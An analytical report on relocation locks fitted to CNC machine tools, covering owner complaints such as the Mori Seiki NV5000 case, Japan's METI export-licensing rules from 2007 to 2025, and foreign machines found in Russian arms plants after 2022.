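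Japanese exporters' 2021 request to METI also suggests that the locks do not report. In it, JMTBA and CISTEC offered photographs as proof that a machine was locked. A maker that received a signal from each locked machine could have offered its own records instead. This is weaker evidence than the makers' own procedures, since officials may simply prefer photographs. METI's definition of a detector also suggests that the locks do not report, since the October 2010 version still mentioned only authentication after a move.

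A machine on a lorry also has no mains power or connection to the factory's network. To report its position, it would need a battery, a mobile or satellite connection and an antenna that worked from inside a crate. Shipping companies already use such equipment to track containers, but it adds cost, and somebody has to pay for the connection for as long as the machine is in use.

Some machine tools may still have reported their position. DMG Mori's phrase "GPS-based devices" could include a receiver inside the machine, and a maker could add a transmitter without telling anyone. But the two companies describe checking a machine's position only when someone wants it installed or released. On that evidence, the lock seems to work more like a checkpoint than a tracker. If nobody asks for a code, the maker may never learn that the machine has moved.

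### Connected services are separate

Separately from the lock, makers collect data continuously from some machines. DMG Mori and Haas both offer services that connect a machine to the internet, so that an owner or a technician can see whether it is running, which alarms it has raised and when it needs maintenance. A maker can learn more from this telemetry than from the lock, including how heavily a factory uses a machine, which can't be worked out from a pair of coordinates. The connection may also reveal the machine's rough location, because an internet address usually indicates at least the country.

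Telemetry might therefore help expose the front company in Turkey, for instance by showing that a lathe that supposedly made car parts for one shift a day was running around the clock. That would be weak evidence, since legitimate factories can be that busy too. More detailed data, such as the cutting programs, would reveal much more, but those programs are often a customer's most valuable secrets.

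Owners can normally refuse this kind of monitoring by leaving the machine off the network, because a CNC machine does not need the internet to cut metal. Neither company lists an internet connection for the machine as a condition of unlocking it. At Haas the data goes through the customer's phone, and at DMG Mori an employee takes the reading. Some service contracts could still require a connection in return for remote support or a longer warranty.

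The location check is much harder to refuse. An owner who objects to it can avoid needing a code by never moving the machine, but once the machine has locked, the only authorised way to get it running again is to let the maker learn its location.

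## What owners objected to when their machines locked

The best-known complaint came from the owner of several Mori Seiki NV5000 milling machines, who posted on Practical Machinist, a forum for machinists. The thread, titled "Mori/Ellison gyroscope unlocking", was online by 6 January 2014, when Boing Boing wrote about it and people began arguing over it on several other sites.

### The NV5000 dispute

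According to *High precision machines cannot move without the permission of the manufacturer*, an English version of a Russian summary of the thread, the company bought eight of the mills and soon moved them to another plant, where they would not run. Boing Boing's article mentions only one machine, but a commenter recalling the case later, under Boing Boing's *North Korea owes its nukes to the amazing, flexible CNC mill*, also put the number at eight. The owner had not known that moving the mills would lock them.

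The maker said that American law now required the lock, and that all its future top-end mills would have one. The owner needed a code to restart the machines, and support staff said getting one could take a month. None of these accounts mentions a fee for the code.

A month may not have been the normal wait. One Boing Boing commenter who had read the thread blamed a bad service company that the owner had a contract with. The commenter added that a representative of the maker had quickly replied on the forum, offering to sort the problem out at once if the owner called. How long the mills stood idle is unclear. Even if the representative kept the promise, the owner got that offer by complaining in public, and an owner who only rang the service company might have waited the full month.

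Many of the machinists who replied defended the lock. Some said that Citizen's machines had one too, and attributed this to a Japanese maker having been caught exporting to Iran and North Korea. Others remembered the Toshiba affair of the 1980s, when Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union eight milling machines for submarine propellers. A reader on EEVblog, a forum for electronics engineers, complained that the defenders were "basically screaming" about terrorists. Most of the angry comments that survive come from sites like EEVblog, whose readers mostly don't buy machine tools.

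### Did US law require the lock?

The explanation the owner received was almost certainly wrong. US law restricts where a machine may go and punishes people who send it elsewhere, but no US rule seems to have required a device that stops it from running. Mazak and Haas both seem to have fitted their detectors by choice, and Vernyi, in American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs*, recalled commending Mazak for doing so.

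One Boing Boing commenter said that Mori Seiki left the lock off machines it built in the United States for American customers, which would be very odd if American law required the lock. But the commenter gave no source, and also believed that the German-built machines had the lock, which DMG Mori's 2023 statement contradicts.

Japanese rules explain more of why makers fitted relocation detectors, but not all of it. METI defined the detector in 2009 and came to require one for certain sales, so Japanese makers had a regulatory reason to fit them. But DMG Mori dates its first detectors to 2006.

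A dealer or a customer could easily conclude, mistakenly, that export regulations required the detectors. The Citizen dealer's notice, as it survives in *Miyano Jnc60 Repair Manual*, lists the export regulations of three US departments, adds that Japan has similar laws, and gives this as the reason Citizen "began equipping" its machines with detectors. Forum posters called the device an "ITAR interlock", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and military equipment. Civilian machine tools normally come under the Commerce Department's rules instead.

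The mistake matters to the owner because a legal requirement isn't negotiable. If the maker had said the lock was company policy, the owner could at least have asked for a faster release or a written promise about waiting times.

### Ownership without control

The owner objected mainly on principle, arguing that someone who has bought a machine should be able to do what they like with it. In *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products*, an article on the technology site Techdirt, Moody compared the lock to digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts what people can do with films and games they have bought. Moody worried more that makers of other goods might add similar locks as GPS got cheaper.

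Defenders answered that machine tools are a special case because they can make parts for uranium enrichment plants. That is a good reason to have some kind of lock, but it does not explain why the lock has to stop a machine that has only been moved across the shop floor. Vernyi treated such a move as no big deal because the real target was the resale market, though an owner who has to wait for a code would probably disagree.

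Commenters suggested several narrower locks:

- **Lock by country.** The machine would stop only if it found itself in Iran or another forbidden place. Others replied that GPS works badly inside steel buildings and that a cheap device can fake the signal.
- **Allow a radius.** One engineer proposed a kilometre around the original site. This has the same weakness, because a motion sensor alone can't measure how far a machine has gone.
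- **Allow some time.** A half-hour grace period would let an owner shift a machine within the building. It needs no GPS, and a smuggler could hardly get a machine weighing several tonnes off the premises that quickly, though a patient one might learn to move it in short stages.
- **Reduce the accuracy.** The machine would keep cutting while the owner waited for a code, but too coarsely to count as a controlled item. This might work for a three-axis mill, but the control list counts axes too, so on most five-axis mills the maker would have to switch some off as well.

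No maker appears to have adopted any of these as its lock's normal behaviour. Haas's five-day disable code is the closest to the grace period, but the owner has to arrange it through a dealer beforehand.

Some people defended the lock on different grounds. A commenter on Boing Boing who had repaired such machines for twenty years wrote that a machine needs recalibrating after a move, or it may crash into itself, and that owners who damage one in a careless move then expect the maker to pay under warranty. Another user replied that his firm dragged its machines around "on giant forklifts", had moved premises twice, and had cracked one coolant tank. Commenters under Moody's article pointed out that a warning message, or the service record alone, could protect the maker without stopping the machine.

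Preventing warranty disputes may be a real benefit of these locks, but it is probably not why they exist, since Citizen, Mazak and DMG Mori all gave export control as the reason. Another Techdirt commenter, however, recalled that manufacturers would switch the lock off for a customer who gave up the service contract and signed a waiver. That makes sense if the lock is meant to prevent warranty disputes, but it would defeat a lock meant to stop smuggling.

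### Downtime and fees

The cost of a locked machine is mostly lost production. The commenter who recalled the eight mills thought losing them for a month could seriously harm even a medium-sized company. Nobody in these discussions gave a figure for this cost, and the only documented delay is the NV5000 owner's.

The most useful reply in the EEVblog thread *High end CNC machines lock down when moved* (tesla500, 2014) came from an engineer, who wrote that the lock would not be a major problem if owners could reactivate a machine by phone or online for free, with enough time allowed for local moves. Haas's phone check roughly fits that description, but DMG Mori sends an employee, which is harder to speed up.

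A few people worried that machines could lock when nobody had moved them. One imagined a rival parking a van outside a factory and broadcasting a false GPS signal that placed the machines in Alaska. This attack would work only on a machine that continuously checked its position, but readers of the original thread thought the NV5000 used a motion sensor. Another poster mentioned earthquakes, which seem a more realistic trigger.

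The same engineer who wanted free reactivation suspected that makers would turn it into a "revenue stream". There is little sign of this. Citizen's dealer charged nothing for a new password, and Komatsu marks its compliance report, but not its password, as carrying a fee. A charge would be easiest to justify for DMG Mori's engineer visit, but the company doesn't appear to publish a price for it.

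Boing Boing's article made a more serious accusation, that makers had turned the lock into a business by using it to help repossess machines from customers who fell behind on lease payments. The commenter who had first publicised the thread on Twitter asked for evidence, and the article gives none. The lock is also poorly suited to that purpose. Because it trips only when the machine is moved, it doesn't affect a customer who stops paying and leaves the machine in place, although it might discourage one from hiding the machine in another building. Haas built a separate lock to stop machines when payments were late.

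### A maker that refuses or closes

tesla500 asked what would happen if the manufacturer went under, "or just decides they don't like you". The owner would then have a machine that worked only as long as it stayed put. A commenter on Techdirt imagined this happening just as the lease on the building ran out.

Another Techdirt commenter had worked on machines twenty or thirty years old whose control systems came from companies that no longer existed. METI's 2025 flowchart for classifying used machine tools also allows for defunct makers. At one step, an exporter other than the maker gets the maker's confirmation that a machine less than twenty years old is not controlled. If the maker has dissolved, the exporter can show proof of that instead, such as a notice in the official gazette. Owners of locked machines have no equivalent published procedure. JMTBA advises them to contact the manufacturer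 and names nobody else to try.

One commenter suggested settling the matter in the purchase contract. That could work if the maker refuses unreasonably, but it would be little help if the maker goes bankrupt, unless the contract also requires a third party to hold the code.

Others proposed getting round the lock. One poster thought the owner could simply hack it, and another claimed that machines with hacked sensors were already running in forbidden countries, but gave no examples. A third made the more practical suggestion of replacing the maker's controller with a different one, but admitted that the result would not be as good. Someone on Techdirt warned that the job might mean replacing sensors and motors too. The converted machine may be good enough for a hobbyist making ordinary parts. A smuggler can also replace the controller, but a poor conversion would matter more to a weapons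 programme that bought the machine for its accuracy.

As for refusal, the commenter who disputed the repossession claim argued that a maker that used the lock to bully customers would quickly lose market share, because Makino, Okuma, Citizen and several others sold comparable machines. But Citizen fitted the same kind of lock, and apparently Okuma did too, which weakens the argument. A customer who left Mori Seiki because they objected to the lock itself would have had fewer alternatives than that list suggests, although one who left over slow service could still have found a maker that responded faster.

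### Selling a machine that locks

One Boing Boing commenter wrote that if the maker ever closed, its machines would become "effectively unsellable". Others worried about ordinary sales, and asked whether a maker would bother to reply to a hobbyist who had bought a machine cheaply. Komatsu's registration service is open to new owners, which is fairly reassuring, though less so for a buyer whom Komatsu might not want to register.

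Dealers' terms for used machines leave most of this risk with the buyer. King Surplus' *Mazak Megaturn Nexus 900 CNC Vertical Turning Center* is a listing for a lathe built in 2013. Mazak had begun fitting detectors to everything it made six years earlier, so the lathe presumably left the factory with one. The seller disclaims liability for control failures and for any defect discovered after purchase, warns that equipment "may fail immediately upon buyer operation", and accepts no returns. The listing doesn't include a relocation lock among the risks. A buyer who found the lathe locked after moving it would almost certainly have to take that up with Mazak.

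MachineHub's *Mazak VCN 510C-II CNC Vertical Machining Center*, a listing for an online auction in March 2026, has similar terms. The machine is sold "as is, where is", and the buyer is responsible for inspecting and removing it. Payment was due on 18 March and removal by 27 March. A careful bidder would call Mazak before bidding, because inspection would not help much with a relocation lock. A machine can run normally in the seller's building and lock only after the buyer has paid and moved it.

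Sellers of old machinery disclaim nearly everything, so these terms are not a response to the lock. Neither listing shows that buyers pay less for a machine with a detector, though any discount could easily be too small to notice beside the effects of age and wear. One commenter on Techdirt expected the detector to help resale, because a buyer would pay more for equipment that the maker was known to have installed properly.

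### Complaints and lost sales

None of this is evidence that customers stopped buying. The closest thing to a refusal is a post on EEVblog from someone in Poland who would tell the maker to take its machines away and would buy from "people who don't impose dumb regulations". The post was hypothetical, and it was the poster's friend who had a machine shop. The NV5000 owner had bought eight mills without knowing about the lock, so that purchase does not show whether the company would have accepted the lock. The accounts of the thread do not record whether the company bought from Mori Seiki again.

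At least one Mazak customer seems to have taken the lock calmly. In *New Mazak center*, a post on the engineering forum Eng-Tips, the user dicer mentioned that a newly delivered machining cell would not start if somebody had moved it, and asked only whether the system used a switch or a strain gauge. Contented owners rarely post, so forums probably exaggerate how much owners minded. Forums also miss buyers who quietly chose another brand, and no published sales figures show how many did.

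### Objections to data collection

Very few people objected to what the maker might learn. One poster on EEVblog wondered whether the machines also had mobile data links, as many new cars did, and called that a "huge security backdoor". A commenter on Techdirt found it "plain creepy" that GPS might alert the manufacturer to a careful move. When another commenter there tried to turn the discussion to surveillance, someone replied that the topic had nothing to do with surveillance or privacy.

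Both worries concerned reports that the locks probably did not send. People who understood the device as a tilt switch with a password had no reason to fear for their data, and complained about the password instead. The 2014 arguments are a poor guide to how Haas's customers feel about data collection, because its phone check, which does collect data, came more than ten years later.

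## Japan's licensing rules for machines with relocation detectors, 2007 to 2025

If any government's export rules encouraged the lock on the NV5000 mills, they were Japan's rather than America's. For several years, METI did not require relocation detectors. It first praised makers that fitted them, then offered those makers less paperwork, and only in 2014 made the detector a condition for one kind of sale.

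### Praise, then less paperwork

METI's praise appeared in an otherwise stern notice of 5 March 2007. Companies were repeatedly suspected of breaking the export law, and the UN Security Council had passed sanctions resolutions against North Korea and Iran in 2006. METI reported that officials had made 116 on-site inspections that year. They mostly found faults in how exporters screened deals and controlled shipments, and some companies were breaking their licence conditions or assurances.

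METI asked exporters to do more to prevent diversion and unapproved re-transfer. It mentioned as an encouraging example that some machine-tool makers had begun to introduce devices that detect when a machine is moved. At this stage, the makers seem to have received nothing in return beyond this mention.

On 20 November 2009, METI stopped requiring its consent for moves of machines with a detector to another plant in the same country, as long as nobody else acquired the machine or the right to use it. Until then, an owner who had signed the usual assurance had to ask the exporter before such a move, and METI also had to agree. Buyers of machines with a detector could now sign a version of the assurance that left these moves out of the consent procedure.

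To qualify, the exporter had to send METI a written confirmation from the maker on three points:

1. The detector would reliably sense any move off the floor where the machine first stood, and would stop the machine from running. METI's examples were a move to another factory, to another building on the same site and to another floor of the same building.
2. The maker would keep the unlock code and tell nobody else without the exporter's agreement.
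3. When somebody asked for the code, the maker would immediately seek the exporter's consent.

The exporter also promised to check, when the maker contacted it, that the user was not breaking another commitment in the assurance, presumably the one about weapons. The rules treat the maker and the exporter separately because the two can be different companies, as when a trading house handles the sale.

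Suppose a car-parts firm wanted to move a grinder from Bangkok to a new plant in Rayong. Under the old procedure, the firm wrote to the exporter, the exporter went to METI, and the firm had to wait for both to agree before moving the grinder. Under the new one, it could move the grinder immediately, but the machine would not start in Rayong until the maker had asked the exporter and released the code.

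The owner therefore still needed the exporter's consent, but now to restart the grinder rather than to move it, and METI was no longer involved. This was quicker, but the owner had more to lose, because an exporter with doubts could leave the grinder idle in a plant the owner had already prepared for it. Owners still had good reason to contact the exporter before a move.

The first condition also helps explain why the locks respond to short moves, which owners disliked. One engineer in the Boing Boing discussion wanted the lock to ignore any move within a kilometre, but a maker could not have given METI the guarantee for such a lock, because it would miss a move to the building next door. A lock could ignore a move across the same floor and still qualify, but a motion sensor can't easily distinguish the far end of the workshop from the floor above. A maker that has signed a guarantee will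 probably make the sensor too strict rather than too lenient.

In the same package, METI planned a bulk licence for exports to wholly Japanese-owned subsidiaries abroad, if the parent company supervised and audited how they handled the goods. Here too, officials gave up one of their own checks because a company had taken on the job. METI also warned that it might publish the names of users who broke their assurances.

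### The 2010 replacement

A new notice replaced the first one on 18 October 2010, after less than a year. METI kept the same conditions but extended the concession from machine tools to everything in the same entry of the control list. The rest of that entry covers precision measuring machines, so METI dropped the words "machine tool" from the name of the device.

Mitutoyo had illegally sold measuring machines, two of which ended up in Libya. Relocation detectors would suit these machines because, like machine tools, they are expensive, long-lived and easy to resell. It is unclear whether any maker of measuring equipment took up the offer.

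The concession has probably lost much of its value since then. It helped owners whose assurance required consent for every move. The newer End-Use Certificate requires the exporter's consent before the machine leaves the country, so an owner who signed one can usually move it to another plant in the same country without asking, whether or not it has a detector.

### Machines that leave Japan without a buyer

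In a stock sale, the exporter ships a machine to a dealer abroad before a customer has ordered it. The dealer can then deliver within days, while a customer who orders from Japan has to wait for the licence and the voyage. But the officials who license the export can't assess the end user, because there isn't one yet. They have to rely on the dealer to choose a suitable customer later and get the right signatures.

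On 17 March 2014, METI added an item about stock sales to the questions and answers on its website. METI would now allow stock sales of controlled machine tools to destinations in its *ro* group only if the machine had a relocation detector. The group included China, India and much of Southeast Asia.

The effect depended on the country. Makers could sell from stock in China and India for the first time. In several Southeast Asian countries, METI had already been allowing stock sales without a detector, so the same sentence on the website made the rules there stricter.

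METI's reason, as the industry understood it, was that users kept breaking the assurances on stock machines. The detector suits that problem well because a machine in a dealer's warehouse has to move at least once more to reach a customer. If the detector is already active, the machine locks on the way, and the maker can check who the customer is before it releases the code. METI could not make that check when it issued the licence.

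### The 2015 petition and the cost of a lock

CISTEC's machine-tool subcommittee wrote to METI on 5 February 2015, asking it to drop the detector requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam. It argued that these seven places bought many Japanese machines, had close ties with Japan and, in its words, were not involved in developing nuclear weapons. It did not object to the rule for China and India, and called it reasonable that detectors had opened those markets to stock sales.

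That last argument is weaker than it sounds. Malaysia was not trying to build a bomb in 2001 either, but a factory there made centrifuge parts for Libya, and the Mitutoyo machines had reached it through Singapore. The risk from a stock machine depends on where it might go next, so a busy trading country with many second-hand dealers could be a greater worry than a country with a closely watched weapons programme.

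The subcommittee took its better arguments, which were about cost, from a survey of CISTEC's members. One member answered that a detector left small lathes unable to compete on price. If the sensor, its batteries and the work of issuing codes added a hypothetical ¥300,000 to every machine, the price of a ¥30 million machining centre would rise by 1 percent and that of a ¥5 million lathe by 6 percent. Few buyers would reject the machining centre over that increase, but the lathe might well lose sales to a rival's.

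For makers that had to send a technician from Japan to enter the code, a flight to Hanoi, for example, plus a hotel and two or three days of staff time could easily cost more than the sensor. This expense could arise at every sale of a stock machine, because the machine moves from the dealer to the customer. The customer would also have to wait for the technician.

Limiting who could enter codes did reduce a risk, however. A dealer who can unlock machines independently can also unlock one for the wrong customer, as Haas later found with its payment codes in Russia. A remote check like the one Haas now uses would have been cheaper than a flight. Japanese makers might have been able to do something similar in 2015 with an emailed photograph, if METI had accepted it.

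Survey respondents also complained that it was unfair for honest local dealers to carry the same burden as those that had broken their promises, so the subcommittee wanted METI to penalise the offenders individually. That would certainly have been cheaper, but penalties do little to deter a front company, whereas a detector at least lets the maker refuse to unlock a relocated machine before it can be used again.

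The complaint that American and European rivals carried a lighter burden is harder to dismiss. METI's conditions applied to exports from Japan, so they could not bind a German or American company shipping from its own country. DMG Mori's German subsidiary traditionally built machines without detectors, so a customer in Thailand who disliked the lock could have bought a German-built machine instead. This doesn't prove that Japanese makers lost orders.

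METI does not appear to have published a reply. It probably did not simply agree, because in 2025 it still treated a detector as a reason to ease licensing for exports to three of the seven places.

### Should a locked machine count as a broken promise?

By October 2021 the industry was instead asking for incentives to fit detectors. JMTBA and a CISTEC committee wrote to METI, quoting its praise from 2007 and asking it to show its appreciation in how it administered the rules. Akihito Shibata, who headed the committee, had also led the subcommittee behind the 2015 petition.

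Their request concerned machines that somebody had moved, resold or re-exported without the consent that the assurance required. If the detector had worked and the machine could not cut anything, they argued, it could not make weapon parts either, so METI should not count the case as a breach. This would apply whether or not the exporter had already begun consulting METI when the move happened. In place of a report of a broken assurance, the exporter would file the ordinary form for requesting consent, with three photographs:

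- the whole machine, from an angle that included the control panel
- evidence that the detector had locked it, such as the message on the panel
- the serial number

METI would then consider whether to allow the new location or owner. The associations also wanted METI to excuse the Japanese exporter from corrective guidance, in which officials tell a company to improve its controls. Exporters had good reason to want this, because they could do everything properly and still have to explain to METI why an overseas customer had sold a machine without telling them.

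The request extended the logic of the 2009 concession, which also let an owner move a machine first and get consent before restarting it. But METI had limited that concession to moves within one country by the same owner. The associations now wanted lenient treatment for unapproved resales and re-exports too, which the system exists to prevent. Even if the machine is locked, its transfer to an unknown party in another country is more serious than a move within the owner's building.

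The photographs would be reasonable evidence that a particular machine was locked on the day they were taken, but they would not show METI where it was or whether it would still be locked a month later. A skilled buyer could try to replace the controller, which forum users had already discussed as a way around the lock. The associations' claim that a locked machine carries no security risk is therefore too strong, though the risk is smaller than with a working machine.

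If an unapproved sale had no consequences as long as the machine locked, some owners would stop asking for approval in advance and leave the buyer to deal with the locked machine. But the existing rule gave exporters a reason to keep quiet about a machine they had found in the wrong place, and they might report more if they had less to fear. METI could have tested this by excusing only exporters that came forward promptly.

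METI doesn't seem to have published an answer to this request either.

### The 2025 bulk licence

The next incentive, in April 2025, changed which licences exporters could use rather than how breaches were treated. From 28 May 2025, METI made the special general bulk licence available for machine tools with relocation detectors going to India, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore. This is one of the broader types of bulk licence, which let an exporter make many shipments without applying for each one.

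Exporters that use it have to meet several conditions:

- The end user must be known, so the licence does not cover stock sales.
- The exporter must get a signed end-use assurance before shipping.
- Before the first shipment, the exporter must notify METI of the buyer, the end user, the address where the machine will stand and what it will be used for.
- Twice a year, the exporter must report every sale, with the model, price, user and address. It has to file a report even if it has sold nothing.

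Once METI has accepted a notification about a customer, the exporter does not have to list that customer again, so the rules reduce paperwork most for makers that sell repeatedly to the same factories. A maker with one order from a new customer in Pune still has to describe the customer, get the signature and report the sale, but it no longer needs an individual licence.

METI's May 2025 slides presented the change as streamlining bulk licences, which is true for machines with detectors. But the new licensing table made licensing harder for machines without them, because exporters could previously use a narrower type, the specific bulk licence, for either kind. That licence is for exporters who trade steadily with the same customer, which normally means at least six licences within a year.

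| Machine tools going to the four countries | Bulk licences before 28 May 2025 | Bulk licences since then |
|---|---|---|
| With a relocation detector | Specific | Special general or specific |
| Without one | Specific | None |

A maker that sold regularly to a factory in Singapore and had never fitted detectors thus lost its bulk licence and had to apply for individual licences again. METI still allowed these sales without a detector, but they now required more paperwork. Measuring machines had shared in the 2010 concession, but the new bulk licence covers only machine tools, so a measuring machine for the four countries now seems to need an individual licence even if it has a detector.

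METI did not explain why it chose these four countries. India has nuclear weapons, so METI can't have been selecting only countries without them. The Mitutoyo case may help explain the choice of Singapore and Malaysia, since a lock is most useful where the first customer may be honest but the machine may later be moved to another country. But the same reasoning would apply to Thailand, which is not in the group. Trade and diplomatic ties may have mattered as much as the risk of diversion.

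The exporters' half-yearly reports tell METI where these machines are meant to be, but only as of the time of sale. If an Indian firm later moves its lathe to another plant in India, the lathe should lock, and the maker and exporter should learn of the move. METI may not learn of it, because it stopped requiring its own consent for such moves. An official who visited the original address five years later could find the lathe gone and have to ask the exporter where it was.

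METI tightened the rules for used machines at the same time. An exporter that did not build the machine can measure its accuracy and argue that it falls outside the control limits. If the machine is less than twenty years old, the exporter must now check those measurements with the maker and then notify METI. Customs officers look for proof that METI has accepted the notification. One likely reason for the change is that a worn mill may test as too inaccurate to need a licence, then become accurate enough to need one after its next owner replaces a few parts. This check gives makers some influence over second-hand exports from Japan, even when the machine has no lock.

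### When makers wanted the rule

METI's 2025 reform did not give the industry what it asked for in either petition, but it is closer to the 2021 request because it offers a reward for fitting detectors. The new bulk licence excludes stock sales, so it does not meet the industry's 2015 request to sell machines without detectors from stock in Southeast Asia.

Across these years, the makers' associations judged the detector largely by the sales terms attached to it. They welcomed it when it allowed stock sales to China and India, but objected to it, in the same item on METI's website, when it became a condition for sales they were already making. The hardware cost the same regardless of country, so their reactions must have differed mainly because of what the makers received in return.

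Citizen, DMG Mori and Mazak all began fitting detectors before METI offered any concession, so licensing rewards don't fully explain why makers adopted them. Concern about diversion, or about what a scandal like Mitutoyo's could do to an exporter, was apparently enough to persuade these three. The rewards may have mattered more to makers that had held back, but METI has published no figures on how many companies fitted detectors after 2009 or how many exporters used the concession.

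The industry may also have been more divided than the petitions suggest, since associations write on behalf of all their members and their letters don't show who argued for what. The complaints in 2015 came from makers of small lathes and companies without service networks abroad. A large maker that already fitted detectors and had technicians in Bangkok would have lost very little under METI's rule, and might have gained customers from smaller Japanese rivals. The same large makers are also the most obvious beneficiaries of the 2025 bulk licence.

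As far as the published documents show, the machines' owners had no part in any of these exchanges. The exporter benefited most, by having to file fewer applications, although customers also gain if their machines arrive sooner. An Indian factory that buys a lathe under the new licence may get it some weeks earlier, but for as long as it owns the lathe, it will need a code from the maker whenever it wants to move the machine.

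## Foreign machine tools in Russian arms plants after 2022

A relocation detector acts only when someone moves the machine, and most of the foreign machine tools now making Russian weapons have probably stayed where their makers delivered them. Ukrainian military intelligence has identified nearly 1,400 Western machines at more than 160 Russian arms plants. *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025), an article by the Ukrainian research group StateWatch, estimates that over 80 percent of these machines arrived before the full-scale invasion of February 2022.

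### How Ukraine counted the machines

The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine opened its database to the public in July 2024 and keeps adding to it. By 29 April 2026 it listed 1,635 machines from 444 makers at 218 plants, according to Business & Human Rights Centre's *Ukrainian Govt exposes foreign technology fuelling Russia's war*. Germany has the most makers (112), followed by Taiwan (58). China has 33, so "foreign" describes the list better than "Western". The tank maker Uralvagonzavod had over 260 entries in September 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's largest tank manufacturer uses hundreds of units of foreign equipment* (2025) reported that the plant had acquired the vast majority of this equipment before the war, when Russia was re-equipping its arms industry.

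Much of the evidence comes from Russian factory videos, leasing contracts and state procurement documents. In a 2017 video of Kalashnikov's production lines, for example, analysts recognised Japanese lathes from Okuma and a German turning and milling centre. The footage also shows rows of finished firearms. The records vary in detail. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Universal machining centre DMU 80T duoBLOCK* (2014) gives the model, its Siemens control and the product (aircraft radar and navigation equipment), but no serial number. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Universal machining centre DMU 125 FD duoBLOCK* (2024), on a machine linked to military satellites, includes one.

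This method is better at identifying early arrivals than recent ones. A lathe in a 2017 video was there before 2022, but one that first appears in a 2024 video may have arrived years earlier or just before filming. Plants have probably also become more careful about what they publish since the invasion, which would make recent arrivals harder to find. The 80 percent estimate is therefore plausible for the machines in the database but may be too high for all the foreign machines in use. The database's total is also an imperfect count of the machines now in use. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *DIU expands list of foreign equipment fueling russia's military-industrial complex* (2026) describes the agency's addition of 66 machines in April 2026, but these were newly found and had not necessarily just arrived. Some of those found in old footage may since have broken down.

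Neither of the two DMU records has a field for a relocation detector, but the makers' names give some indication of which machines have one. Citizen and Mazak are both in the database and have fitted detectors to every new machine since 2007, so some machines in Russian arms plants very likely have one, though all the Citizen and Mazak machines there could predate 2007. The DMU 80T probably has no lock, because DMU is a German-built series and the record dates from 2014, before DMG Mori's German subsidiary joined the group.

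Makers could answer this question for their own machines. Given a lathe's serial number, Mazak could presumably look up when it built the machine, whether it fitted a detector and where it last issued a code. The Business & Human Rights Centre wrote to 425 of the makers and received 40 replies. Citizen, Mazak, Haas and Okuma did not answer. Most of those that replied said they had stopped dealing with Russia in 2022, and several said they had sold the machines in question before then.

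### DMG Mori and the Ulyanovsk factory

DMG Mori has more machines in the database than any other maker, according to StateWatch. It also had a factory in Ulyanovsk, Russia. Agentstvo, a Russian news outlet, reported in *One of the world's largest machine tool manufacturers might have been supplying* (2024) that more than 30 Russian defence companies, including the aircraft maker Sukhoi, bought DMG Mori machines before the war.

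The company announced in March 2022 that it had stopped all business in Russia. In September 2023, Agentstvo and the German newspaper Die Zeit reported that its Russian subsidiary was still making sales. NACP's *International sponsors of war* (2023), a statement by Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, put those sales at $16 million in the second half of 2022, citing Die Zeit and a Ukrainian think tank. The main customers were firms linked to the subsidiary's former staff. In July 2022, two machines also went to Promtech-Dubna, which was under US and EU sanctions and supplied missile and fighter-jet makers. Leave Russia, a website that tracks corporate withdrawals, cites a Moscow court decision on machine components the subsidiary supplied in July and August 2022.

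DMG Mori called the accusation "100% false". In a press statement of 29 September 2023, *Activities in Russia*, the company said it had supplied no machines or components to Russia since the invasion and had cut every IT link to its Russian sites so that they could not keep operating. But it conceded that machines already in Russia had very probably left those sites without management's knowledge or consent.

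An internal investigation that autumn put the number at 122, all built in Russia. In a reply to Business & Human Rights Centre, DMG Mori (2024) wrote that employees had sold them on their own authority to three buyers from "the civil sector". Grothe (2024), in *Machines from German company apparently still traded in Russia*, a report for the German broadcaster MDR, quoted an earlier press release in which the company said the three firms had bought almost all of the machines and resold them to Russian customers. DMG Mori was therefore describing resellers, and it has not said who uses the machines now.

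It is also unclear whether the sellers still worked for DMG Mori. StateWatch describes them as former employees, but the company's 2024 reply reads as if they were the few people it had kept on in Moscow for administration. If so, its supervision had failed badly, even if nobody at headquarters knew about the sales.

The documents that Agentstvo and MDR reported on in June 2024 are harder for DMG Mori to explain. A seller of new equipment in Russia needs a declaration of conformity. Between 2022 and 2024, Finval Energo, a long-standing trading partner, obtained declarations for 42 machines from the Ulyanovsk factory. One declaration, dated 30 January 2024, covered 20 machines under a contract from November 2023, after DMG Mori had announced the results of its investigation. The factory had also told a Russian court that it was importing components to produce metal-cutting equipment. Customs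 data showed $1.6 million of goods going from a German supplier to a Turkish firm, with Ulyanovsk as the final address. DMG Mori maintains that production had stopped completely and that the remaining workers were only preserving the plant.

Grothe pointed out that a declaration does not prove a sale, and Finval may never have received those 20 machines. Even so, the documents are good evidence that people in Ulyanovsk kept trading machines and perhaps assembling them. They are much weaker evidence that managers in Germany or Japan knew.

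Nobody has reported whether the 122 machines had relocation detectors, but they probably did not. The factory belonged to the German subsidiary, which did not traditionally fit them. If the machines had detectors, DMG Mori could also have answered the accusations by saying that they would not run without its code. It told the Centre only that it was "expanding the installation" of such devices.

On 17 February 2024 Vladimir Putin put the factory under the control of Russia's federal property agency. DMG Mori reported that it had lost control and sought compensation from the German government, which had guaranteed the investment. By that summer the factory had 40 workers and was hiring more, and it said most of its former staff had returned. StateWatch cites Russian media reports that in autumn 2025 the factory exhibited copies of two DMG Mori models as its own products.

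### Why a lock may make no difference

The most common reason is probably that the maker delivered the machine directly to the arms plant. The maker or its dealer then supplies the first code during installation, and after that the detector only discourages the plant from moving the machine. Makers often assumed, according to StateWatch, that machines going to Russia would make car parts or household appliances. No general ban stopped these sales, though some may still have been illegal, because in 2014 the EU prohibited exports of dual-use goods to Russia for military use. Either way, stopping them would have meant checking the customer before delivery.

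A customer can also switch to military work without moving its machines. Suppose a factory in Samara bought a mill in 2015 to make pump housings, signed a promise to use it only for civilian work, and kept that promise until it took an order for missile parts in 2023. A motion sensor can't detect that breach. Before the war, a visiting service engineer might have noticed it, but a maker that has left the country no longer sends engineers and has little influence over the owner. DMG Mori wrote in another reply to the Centre that its machines still in Russia "have long been owned by the customers that bought them".

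A machine that locks after being moved stays locked only if everyone who can issue the unlock code refuses to. Employees or a local service firm who can issue codes may gain more by helping the customer, especially if the maker has just dismissed them. DMG Mori's usual procedure, in which export-control staff register the site and an employee visits, would make this harder if the company followed it. The best evidence that people close to a maker do release machines improperly is that Haas's Russian dealer obtained payment-lock codes for firms under sanctions.

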